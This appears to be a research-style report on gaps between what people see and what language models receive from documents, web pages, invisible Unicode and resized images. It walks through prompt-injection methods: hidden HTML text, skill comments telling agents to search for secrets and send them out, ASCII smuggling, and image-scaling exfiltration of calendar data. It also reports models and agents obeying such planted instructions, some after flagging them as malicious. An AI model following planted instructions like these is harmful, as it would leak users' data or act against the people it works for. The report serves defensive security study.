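| Company | Product | Overall | Scaled total | Hidden claim | Hidden prefix | Missing footer | Swapped parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini (chat) | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
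| Google | Antigravity (agent) | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude (chat) | 80% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code (agent) | 24% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT (chat) | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Codex (agent) | 82% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot (chat) | 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 86% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

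Overall, the documents misled the products in 64% of trials, including 75% of those with chat assistants and about 54% of those with coding agents. The scaled total misled them most often, in 88% of trials. Even the two most resistant products each had a document that misled them every time.

Products from the same company often had very different results. Claude's chat assistant was misled in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. Google's Gemini was misled in 100% and its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. But OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was misled about twice as often as ChatGPT, and Microsoft's two products were misled about equally often.

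Judging from the coding agents' logs, this may be because Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on the text from a standard extractor, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and looked through its parts. When an agent took the necessary step, such as applying the number format or opening the footer, it gave the right answer and often explained the discrepancy. Antigravity did about as well as Claude Code even though it used a smaller model. An agent may also choose different steps each time, which would explain why the same slide misled Copilot CLI in only three of ten trials.

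Even within each company, the chat assistants and agents are hard to compare. The chat assistants were asked only to summarize the file, while the agents received requests specific to each document, such as a question about the total due on an invoice. The products may also have used different models. Li used only a few documents, all designed to mislead, so the 64% does not estimate how often ordinary files cause errors.

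Liu and colleagues built 210 documents from excerpts of real financial reports, ten for each of their 21 constructs, and sent each one ten times to four services that accept Office files through an API. The answers contained the planted fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service. When the researchers removed the construct and kept everything else, none of 840 answers contained the planted fact.

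They also compared models that shared an ingestion path. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 all let through the same 16 constructs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had identical results. By contrast, GLM's web chat let through five constructs that its API did not, although the company gave the same model name for both. A software update can also change what gets through. One version of Pandoc, a common document converter, missed text in a box outside the page, but a later version returned it.

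### Changing only the text

A commercial product does not show the text its model received. When the product gives a wrong answer, the conversion may have caused the error, or the model may have received the right text and misunderstood it. Liu and Ming's PDF study did not determine which had happened. Li addressed this question in a controlled experiment that gave the same converted text to models from three companies.

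Li took four of the five documents and made a clean version of each, with the same visible content in a form that extractors handle correctly. In the clean manual, for example, the pressure limit was in the main text. Li ran both versions through Markitdown and gave the resulting text to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, with the same question each time. (The slide was left out because extractors disagree about its order, so no single output would have represented it.)

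All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials with the text from each crafted document. They reported a total of 1,000,000 and a certification that the page did not mention, and they said that a pressure limit was "not stated" and a transfer was "unauthorized". They gave the right answer every time with the text from the clean documents.

The model and the question stayed the same, so only the extracted text can account for the difference. The models could answer the questions, since they answered correctly on the clean versions. While testing Prism, a defense that reconstructs what a person sees in a document, Li gave the same three models text extracted from 28 more crafted documents, and all 84 answers were wrong.

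No model flagged the thousandfold increase in the total. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, and they added up because the extractor had returned those unscaled too. Such a check is a sensible precaution, but it could not reveal the increase here because every number had come through the same conversion.

The experiment shows that the converted text is enough to cause the error, but the result may not carry over to real products. Li's prompt told the models to use only the extracted text, so they could not reopen the file or look at the page, as some coding agents did. A model with access to other evidence might not make the same mistake.

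### Why resistance to commands is not enough

The false total in Li's spreadsheet, like the invented deposit on the carpenter's invoice, contains no command, so a model that ignores commands will still report it. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argued that defenses that look for hidden commands cannot stop an attacker who supplies false information, because true and false claims generally look alike. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about a detector that detects when a document has diverted a model from its task, since a document that only makes a false claim causes no diversion.

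In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts against the best current defenses for agents, while injected false data succeeded in up to 50%. The false data was disguised as information from a trusted source, so it differs somewhat from a wrong number in a spreadsheet. Still, the results show that a defense can block almost all injected instructions but do little to stop injected false data.

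False claims do not always work, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which eight models reviewed a piece of code with planted comments saying it had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the models' verdicts, plausibly because the models could assess the code directly.

Schlichtkrull's own test also suggests that other evidence makes a large difference. Each of 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, had to decide whether to pass on information from a misleading document returned by a search. Without help, the models passed it on in 62% to 98% of cases. With a fact-check and a warning about the source, they did so in 0% to 32%. A claim on a public website can be checked in this way, but there may be no outside source to check a private invoice against. The best evidence against a false total is then the page the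 user sees, which a model that receives only extracted text does not have.

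## What do web pages and plain text contain that the screen does not show?

To draw a web page, a browser combines the description sent by the server with styling rules, pictures and scripts. Scripts are small programs that can add or remove text after the page has loaded. An assistant can collect the page at any stage of this process, and the stage determines how much unseen material the assistant gets.

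### Five forms of one page

Suppose the carpenter has a website whose home page shows a photograph and the words "Bookcases from $480". The server's reply begins with *response headers*, short lines that tell the browser things like the file's type and how long to keep a copy. The page follows in HTML, which uses tags to mark text as a heading, a link or a paragraph. The HTML may contain a *comment*, a note for whoever maintains the site, and *metadata*, such as a summary for search engines. A styling rule may hide a menu meant only for phones. A visitor sees none of this, but anyone who opens the page's source code can read most of it.

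The model behind an assistant may receive the page in any of five forms.

| Form | What it contains | Unseen material it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response | The server's reply, before a browser processes it | Headers, comments, metadata and text that styling hides |
| Extracted text | The words that remain after software strips the tags | Text that styling hides, with no sign that it was hidden |
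| Element tree | The browser's working copy of the page, after scripts have run | Comments, metadata, text that styling hides and text that scripts add |
| Accessibility tree | The browser's outline of the page for screen readers | Picture descriptions, labels for blind users and some text that is off the screen or the same color as the background |
| Screenshot | The pixels of the drawn page | Almost none, apart from text too faint for people to notice |

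The accessibility tree leaves out elements that the page has set not to display, because a screen reader should not read them aloud. It usually keeps text that is the same color as the background, because color does not matter to a listener. Only the screenshot is based on what a person sees.

HTML can take up many times as much space as the words it surrounds, so developers have good reason to strip it. Stripping removes the headers and usually the comments, but a sentence that styling had hidden can remain and then look like any other sentence on the page.

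### 15,387 injections

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often real websites use these places to address language models. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

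The search produced 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials, program code or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches in groups and inspected the unclear ones individually. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They accepted every match in a response header as genuine, which is reasonable because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

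These totals are a poor measure of how common injections are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for the phrases. Common Crawl alone gives a better estimate, with 9,676 affected pages on 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. A single template also accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so much of the host count reflects the spread of one piece of text. But the search could find only wording that the researchers had anticipated, so it missed injections in other languages or in images, and any that a site shows only to AI agents.

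Most of the injections were in parts of the server's reply that browsers never display.

| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Elements that a browser can draw on the page | 4,608 | 30% |

The first four rows make up the 70% that no visitor would see. To check the remaining 30%, the researchers opened the pages in a browser in January 2026. By then 1,583 of the injections had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the 2,939 still there, they classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible.

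The number of hidden injections may be somewhat too high. The test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many people can read pale gray text with less contrast than that, and low contrast was the most common reason for counting text as hidden.

### Keeping scrapers out

Many of the injections come from site owners who object to *scrapers*, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train or supply AI systems. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments and posts.

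The researchers sorted the injections by purpose, and one injection could have several. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the model's work, nearly always by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by getting an AI system to include a telltale word when it fills in a form. The researchers call disruption offensive and the other two purposes defensive, but much of the disruption was also aimed at scrapers.

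Attempts to profit from a model's users were less common. About 1,500 injections promoted a product, source or person, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. Of the promotional injections, 48 recommended a job candidate, as hidden text in some CVs does.

The injections also tend to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. Because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, a filter for known wording would catch most of them, but it would miss injections with new wording.

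### The same page in four formats

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow such text. They randomly chose 100 different injections, each with a page that contained it. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. A person then checked each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarizing the page.

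The formats were plain text with the tags stripped, HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser rendered it. The table's last column shows the compliance rate recalculated without the trials that failed.

| Format | Followed the injection | Trial failed | Followed, excluding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
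| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |

Nearly all the failures on HTML and raw responses happened because the page was too long for the model. These failures make the two formats look safer than they are, since a model that cannot process a page cannot follow the instructions in it. But the gap remains when the failed trials are left out. The snapshot is the fairest comparison because it rarely failed, and models followed injections in it less than a third as often as in plain text.

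The three smallest models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance, followed injections in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

The researchers think structure helps because it indicates where a sentence came from. HTML identifies comments, and it can show that a paragraph has no height or has the same color as its background. A model can use this as evidence that the text is not part of the article. Once the tags are gone, nothing distinguishes the hidden sentence from the visible ones.

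The trials do not rule out a simpler explanation for part of the difference, which is that a snapshot may leave out text that the page hides, so the model never receives the instruction. Missing text may also affect the plain-text result, in the opposite direction. Stripping a page removes its headers, so some of the models given plain text may not have received the injection. If so, models follow the injections that survive stripping more than 3.9% of the time.

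The closed models pointed out the injected text in about 25% of their trials, and the smallest models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

The experiment used one harmless task, and the models had no tools for sending messages or buying things. Most of the injections were also crude, because the people who wrote them wanted to annoy scrapers in general and weren't targeting a particular assistant. The low rates are therefore better evidence about the web in October 2025 than about what a determined attacker could achieve.

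### Pages and emails that target assistants

Some sites target a particular system. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described several in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). In December 2025 it found a page advertising military-style glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement. A script creates some of that text in the browser, so software that reads only the server's reply would miss it, but an agent that reads the browser's element tree would receive it.

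Other pages contained instructions meant to make shopping agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a payment account. Unit 42 did not report that any of these attempts worked, and said it knew of no confirmed case of an injection fooling a deployed advertisement reviewer.

Hiding was less common in this collection. About 38% of the injections were in plain view, for example in a page footer, where few visitors look. The two sets of figures describe different parts of the web, because Unit 42 draws on traffic that its company's security products observe, and its categories do not include response headers, which held half of the injections in the larger study.

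Email assistants have the same weakness, because most emails are also written in HTML. In July 2025, the researcher Marco Figueroa showed that hidden text in a message could alter the summary that Google's Gemini gives a Gmail user. This is dangerous because people may trust a warning from their own assistant more than the same warning from a stranger. In Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025), Figueroa compares prompt injections to email macros, the small programs in attached documents that once spread many viruses. Like most published cases involving assistants, his demonstration shows that a product was vulnerable but does not identify anyone who was harmed.

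### A font that hides a danger from the assistant

In most of these cases, the model receives something the person does not see. LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated the reverse in 2026 with a page whose danger was visible to the person but not to the assistant.

The stored text of one web page was mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game, with a short passage that looked like random characters. The page hid the story, and its font drew the random characters as readable English. A visitor therefore saw an invitation to carry out steps on their computer that would have given an attacker remote control of it. Markwood and colleagues used mismatched PDF fonts for a related trick in 2017, but here the browser needs no false record of the text because it draws the shapes that the font supplies.

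In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. None identified the threat, and many encouraged the user to follow the instructions. More pointed questions did not help. All 11 fetched the page's HTML without rendering it, so the result does not cover agents that look at screenshots.

In LayerX's font demonstration, the assistant assessed a story that the user could not see and missed the command displayed on the screen. This is better understood as a false-content attack combined with an omission than as the prompt injection LayerX describes, because the demonstration contained no instruction to the model. LayerX's claim that the attack can compromise every AI system is also too broad for a test of a single page on one kind of assistant.

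The vendors disagreed about whether this was their problem. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, was the only company to address it fully. Google at first gave it high priority, then closed it in January 2026, saying the attack depended too heavily on social engineering, or persuading a person to do something harmful. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser said that such reports were outside the scope of their security programs. Perplexity called it a known limitation of language models and compared it to following bad advice on any website.

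In this scenario, a cautious user has become suspicious and asked for a second opinion, and the assistant answers confidently about a page it has not seen rendered. Nothing happens unless the user runs the command, and a program that pays for reports of software flaws needs limits. But LayerX suggests that an assistant that cannot render a page should avoid calling it safe, and any vendor could adopt that advice without changing how it fetches pages.

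### Comments in agents' instruction files

A *skill* is a file of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as formatting code. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and they are now an open standard that several companies' agents support. People publish skills for others to download, so a stranger may have written the instructions that an agent receives.

Hidden instructions in a skill undermine the usual defense against injection, which is to treat text as material to report on rather than obey. A model can do this with a web page, but a skill is useful only if the model follows it.

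Skills use Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, which many websites display as formatted text. The formatted version omits HTML comments, but an agent that loads the raw file receives them. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a comment to an otherwise ordinary skill, telling the model to search the user's computer for passwords and other secrets and to send data elsewhere. They then asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to format some code.

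Both models proposed sensitive actions unrelated to formatting, but neither did so with the clean version of the skill. When the researchers added a short warning to treat skills as untrusted, both models ignored the comment and reported it to the user.

The study gives only one yes-or-no result for each model and condition. It counted an attack as successful if the answer named one of the sensitive tools, and no tools were run. The results show that a comment can reach a model and influence its plans, but not how often this happens or how reliable the warning is.

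Some evidence of the problem comes from outside the laboratory. *Agent Skills*, an article by the security company Mondoo, describes a public code-review skill with hidden comments containing instructions for the agent to approve certain code automatically and send parts of its conversations to an outside address. The skill had 312 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark or endorse them. Mondoo was relaying other people's research and did not say how many people had used the skill or lost data.

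Anyone who opens the raw file can find a comment like this. With some characters, even that is not enough.

### Characters without a shape

Unicode assigns numbers to letters and symbols, and also to characters with no visible shape. Some of these make software join two neighboring symbols, and others control the direction of the text. *Tag characters* are invisible copies of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode introduced them to mark the language of a passage, but later largely abandoned that use.

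Tag characters now have one everyday purpose. Most national flags in emoji are made from a pair of special letters, but the flags of England, Scotland and Wales consist of a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for the region. Software that knows the code draws the right flag. According to a technical standard that Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* quotes, software that does not know about tags should display nothing for them. (Embrace The Red is the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger.)

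Invisible text of this kind can pass through almost any program that copies text. Unlike white letters on a white page, it does not depend on styling, so converting a web page or document to plain text may not remove it.

Other characters besides tags can be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of Unicode's control and formatting characters in a command window, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of them. The study warns that another program might display some of them, so whether a reader sees a character can depend on which program they use to open the text.

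Language models can read tag characters because they receive text as numbers, and every character has a number, even one that the screen does not show. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* cites the researcher Rich Harang's explanation that the software that divides text into tokens splits each tag character into a marker and something corresponding to the original letter, and the model attends to the letter. Rehberger adds that the training data probably contained such characters.

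On January 11, 2024, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, publicly demonstrated the effect. Goodside pasted an innocent-looking text with invisible instructions into ChatGPT, which produced an image even though the visible text contained no request for one. The technique became known as *ASCII smuggling*, after the older character set that the tags copy.

### How readily models follow invisible text

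A model that can decode invisible text will not necessarily do so unprompted. Graves (2026) tested this distinction in *Reverse CAPTCHA* by giving five models 30 trivia questions. Invisible text beside each question directed the model to a wrong answer. This text used either tag characters or combinations of other invisible characters. Each model answered with and without a tool for running code, and with and without hints about the hidden text. Graves collected 8,308 answers, including some to questions without hidden text.

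With neither hints nor a code tool, the models followed the invisible text in at most 1.1% of cases. With the tool but no hints, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the characters. In the most susceptible combinations, the tool and a full explanation of the code raised it to 98–100%.

An attacker who controls only a web page cannot normally add an explanation to the developer's instructions. Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of what models can decode, and the low rates as a better guide to the risk from an ordinary page. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer current.

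The Claude models could follow instructions hidden in either tags or the other invisible characters. GPT-5.2 followed the other invisible characters up to about 70% of the time when it had a tool and hints, but almost never followed tags. Graves suspects this is because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a 2025 article about a coding agent, suggests a simpler reason, that OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach the model.

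Rehberger used invisible text to make Amp, the agent in that article, use its tools to find a secret key on the user's computer and send it to an outside address. Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, received the report in June 2025 and soon fixed the problem by cleaning the text first.

### Which products remove the characters

The first fixes came in 2024. According to Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, the ChatGPT website stopped processing tag characters before OpenAI's developer interfaces did. Microsoft's Copilot, which Rehberger had shown could leak information from a user's inbox, remained vulnerable until about September 2024.

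Other companies have been slower or less consistent. In October 2025, Android Authority reported on tests by Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail. FireTail then tried a related method, which hides text behind an emoji, in *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026). Rehberger returned to tag characters in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* and placed them in a copy of one of OpenAI's published skills.

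| Date | Tester | Where the text was hidden | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Rehberger | Tag characters | Claude, Gemini, Grok | OpenAI's models |
| October 2025 | Markopoulos | Tag characters | Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot |
| January 2026 | FireTail | Emoji | Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Meta's assistant |
| February 2026 | Rehberger | Tag characters in a skill | Claude's website | Claude Code |

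The results for Claude seem to conflict, probably because they concern different routes by which text reaches the model. A company can remove invisible characters from what users type into a chat and still pass on a skill file unchanged. In early February 2026, Claude Code obeyed the invisible text in Rehberger's skill and ran a command, with the user's approval step switched off. When Rehberger repeated the test on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. Claude's website had no such protection for skills at that time. The article says that GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, was also affected when it used a Claude model.

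Gemini was affected in every test that included it. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by Markopoulos (writing as vict0ni), describes a calendar invitation whose title appeared to be just "Meeting", while Gemini also received invisible text from the sender. An attacker could use this to misrepresent an event to someone who relies on Gemini to read out their calendar. Android Authority suggested that Google was not very concerned about fixing the problem.

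All these tests predate the companies' newest models, so they show which vendors had acted by early 2026 but not which products are safe at the end of the year. Developers can avoid depending on the vendor by removing the characters before the text reaches the model. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* provides code for this and describes a setting in Amazon's Bedrock service that blocks the whole text instead. Developers have to set up either one themselves.

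### From hidden instructions to phishing

In September 2026, Microsoft reported that criminals had used tag characters on a large scale for a purpose other than instructing language models. The company had been searching customers' email for invisible instructions. Its detector found tag characters in about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and in more than 1.3 million the next day.

Nearly all the messages offered loans or business funding, and they came from a changing set of senders with names that sounded like finance companies. There were 2.37 million messages on the busiest day. They continued on weekdays for about three months, and their number fell sharply after May 15.

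In the sample that Microsoft examined, the senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", and none of the messages contained hidden instructions. The recipient saw the normal word, but the character was there so that a spam filter searching for that exact sequence of letters might not find it. A filter that uses a machine-learning model can also fail to recognize the word, because the extra character changes how the word divides into tokens.

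The trick seems to have had limited success against Microsoft's own product, which flagged over 99% of the messages for other reasons, such as the sender's reputation. The company can also run OCR on an image of a message, which recovers the word as the recipient sees it. Microsoft does not say how other companies' filters performed.

The campaign shows that a search for invisible characters will find more than attacks on AI. When Rehberger scanned two public collections of skills, he found many invisible characters but no clear sign of malicious instructions. Most were parts of ordinary emoji, and a few were test cases for security software.

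### What removal costs

Removing every tag character is simple and does little damage. It turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which would matter in a message about a football match but not in most business documents. Microsoft's first detector produced false positives whenever someone used one of those flags, until the company made an exception for the three legitimate sequences.

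The other invisible characters are harder to remove safely. Some Indian scripts use an invisible joining character to control how letters combine, and many emoji depend on the same character. A family emoji, for example, may be several people joined into one picture, and removing the joiners separates them. Graves therefore advises developers to target the patterns that can carry a hidden message rather than delete whole categories of characters. This approach damages less legitimate text, but it covers only the patterns the developer knows about.

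Some people also hide characters for purposes they consider legitimate. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers put tag characters in an assignment, so that they can tell from the response whether a student pasted the text into a chatbot and handed in the result. The paper recommends this over rephrasing the assignment because it leaves the visible wording unchanged. The method works only with chatbots that still read the characters, so it fails when a vendor removes them to protect users.

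## What can image processing reveal to a model but not to a person?

A picture's pixels contain no comments, hidden rows or invisible characters, so a model that receives only pixels avoids most of the differences between what a person sees and what a model receives in documents and web pages. But software also converts pictures, which can change what they show. Models can also read marks too faint or small for a person to notice.

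### From picture to patches

Large images take more computation to process, so many services first shrink any image that exceeds their limits. They then divide it into small squares, called patches, which become tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a patch for Claude is 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one token. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for its newer models. Some products use OCR as well or instead, so the model receives the words in the picture as ordinary text.

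The same picture can reach different models at very different sizes. The table applies the two companies' published rules, at their default settings, to a 3840 × 2160 pixel screenshot from a 4K monitor.

| Model | Size after resizing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1365 × 768 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2048 × 1152 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3840 × 2160 (unchanged) |

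GPT-4o therefore receives about an eighth of the screenshot's pixels. Animated pictures lose more, because Claude receives only the first frame.

### What shrinking does to pixels

A grayscale image stores each pixel as a number, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose a photograph of a finely striped shirt contains a row of eight pixels, and a program has to shrink the row to four.

| Method | Result |
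|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200 |
| Average each pair | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Keep the first pixel of each pair | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep the second pixel of each pair | 200, 200, 200, 200 |

The shirt becomes gray, black or nearly white, depending on how the program shrinks the image. Many programs average neighboring pixels, but they use different weights, so the same file can produce different small images.

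Shrinking also discards information. The pixel pairs (0, 200), (200, 0) and (100, 100) all have an average of 100, so pictures that look different to a person can become identical. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that were identical after resizing, even though the same question had opposite answers for the two originals. Their method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined. More reasoning cannot help a model tell the two images apart, because its input is the same for both. The model needs a different version of the picture, such as an enlarged detail.

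Shrinking an image can also make a hidden shape easier to recognize. Some optical illusions hide a large shape in a detailed scene, and people find it by zooming out. In *SemVink* (2025), models missed the hidden content at full size but recognized it in a much smaller copy, apparently because the fine detail had drawn their attention away from the overall shape.

### Misread print

Suppose the carpenter's customer photographs a paper invoice for $480.00. The decimal point is the smallest mark in the amount, and if shrinking or compressing the image erases it, a model may read $48000, even though no attacker was involved.

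The vendors warn about such errors but don't say how often they occur. Anthropic says Claude may make mistakes with images that are rotated, low-quality or smaller than 200 pixels, and that heavy compression can make text hard to read. OpenAI warns about small or rotated text, non-Latin alphabets, and charts in which solid and dashed lines mean different things.

Reading from pixels can still be more accurate than extracting stored text, as it was in the DAISY Consortium's comparison. But poor photographs and small print are harder to read than a clean page. Wrong digits are also difficult to spot because they still produce a plausible amount, unlike wrong letters, which often produce non-words.

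### Stolen calendar data

Security researchers studied image resizing before chatbots could process pictures. Cakiroglu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2019 study by Xiao and colleagues, who created images whose content changed when software shrank them. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring and colleagues explained why some resizing methods allow this and proposed defenses. Such attacks were usually meant to make a system mislabel a picture.

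The same weakness is more dangerous when the model can read and follow text. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The main target was Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using Gemini from a command window. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, including Google Calendar.

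In one demonstration, a user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. Instructions became readable when software shrank the picture, and Gemini followed them by sending data from the user's calendar to an attacker's email address.

Zapier's default configuration made this possible by marking the service as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran Zapier's actions without asking the user. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the smaller picture. A confirmation request or a preview would have given the user a chance to stop the attack.

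Trail of Bits also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer site Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the picture at full size, so the user saw a harmless image while the model received the scaled-down version. The firm did not report how often the attacks succeeded.

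According to *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of press coverage, Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default configuration, because users had to override safety settings first. This does not contradict Trail of Bits, which was describing Zapier's default, not Google's. But someone who accepts a standard Zapier setup may not realize that it turns off a safeguard in Google's tool.

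### How far the picture has to shrink

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect depends on size. They made 300 pictures of 512 × 512 pixels and asked four commercial models to describe them and report any text. They counted an attack as successful if the model missed the hidden text at full size but reported it in a smaller copy.

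| Size of the smaller copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

A 64 × 64 picture is about the size of an icon. The services in the first table shrink screenshots much less than that, so the highest rate mainly applies to products that process thumbnails. The question also asked about text directly, which probably made the models more likely to report it. At full size, the test measured only what the models could read, so a person looking at the same picture might have noticed the text.

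Zhao and colleagues then put the pictures on web pages and had two models operate a browser. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in about 68% of cases, compared with a baseline of 37%, but took a related harmful action in only 4%, compared with 2.3%. GPT-4o took such an action in 3.7% of cases, compared with 1.7%. If each rate is based on all 300 pictures, each model took only about five or six more harmful actions than at baseline, which could be due to chance.

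Blurring or compressing the pictures barely changed the attacks' success rate. Comparing each picture with nine smaller copies reduced it from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 harmless pictures. But this requires reading every picture ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

### Less automatic shrinking

Some vendors now shrink fewer images. GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original size by default, unless one side is longer than 65,535 pixels. OpenAI rejects images that would need more than 30,000 patches, or about 30 megapixels, instead of shrinking them. Older models such as GPT-5.4 still receive a smaller copy.

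An earlier version of Anthropic's guide described shrinking any image more than 1,568 pixels long. The limit for Claude 4.7 and later is 2,576 pixels, and developers can choose to have larger images rejected. Anthropic's API always rejects oversized screenshots that an agent takes while operating a computer or browser.

Both companies present these options mainly as ways to preserve detail and locate buttons accurately on a screen. The options also prevent the vendor's software from changing the picture unnoticed, though they were probably not a response to Trail of Bits. In April 2026, Google tightened Gemini CLI's rules for trusting folders and permitting tools, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), although it did so because of a different flaw.

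Developers may still shrink images before sending them to a model that accepts full-size ones, because smaller images cost less to process. Anthropic estimates that processing a thousand 4K images with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $19, while a thousand images of 1000 × 1000 pixels cost about $5. It recommends shrinking images when a task does not need the extra detail. OpenAI's "low" setting for GPT-6 Astra fits every image within 512 × 512 pixels.

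### Text too faint to notice

A picture can contain text that its user overlooks even if it isn't resized. If the letters differ only slightly in color from their background, a person may see a blank area, but software can detect the difference in pixel values.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) reported a vulnerability in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Users could take a screenshot of a web page and ask Comet's assistant about it. The assistant extracted barely visible text from the screenshot and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then treated the text as a command and could use the browser's tools to carry it out.

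Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR, but could not confirm this because its code is not public. If Comet did use OCR, the conversion removed the faintness of the letters, which was a useful clue that the text was hidden. Stripping the tags from a web page similarly removes the signs that a sentence was hidden.

The researchers told Perplexity about the flaw on October 1 and published it on October 21, without mentioning a fix. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Fellou, another browser they tested, resisted hidden instructions somewhat but followed visible ones on a page when the user had only asked it to open the page.

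Coding assistants may also process pictures that their users never open. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) relays an announcement by the security company DeepKeep about near-invisible instructions placed in an image in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that an attacker could use. DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. The announcement is evidence that the attack is possible but not that it is reliable, because it gives no success rates and DeepKeep sells security products for AI.

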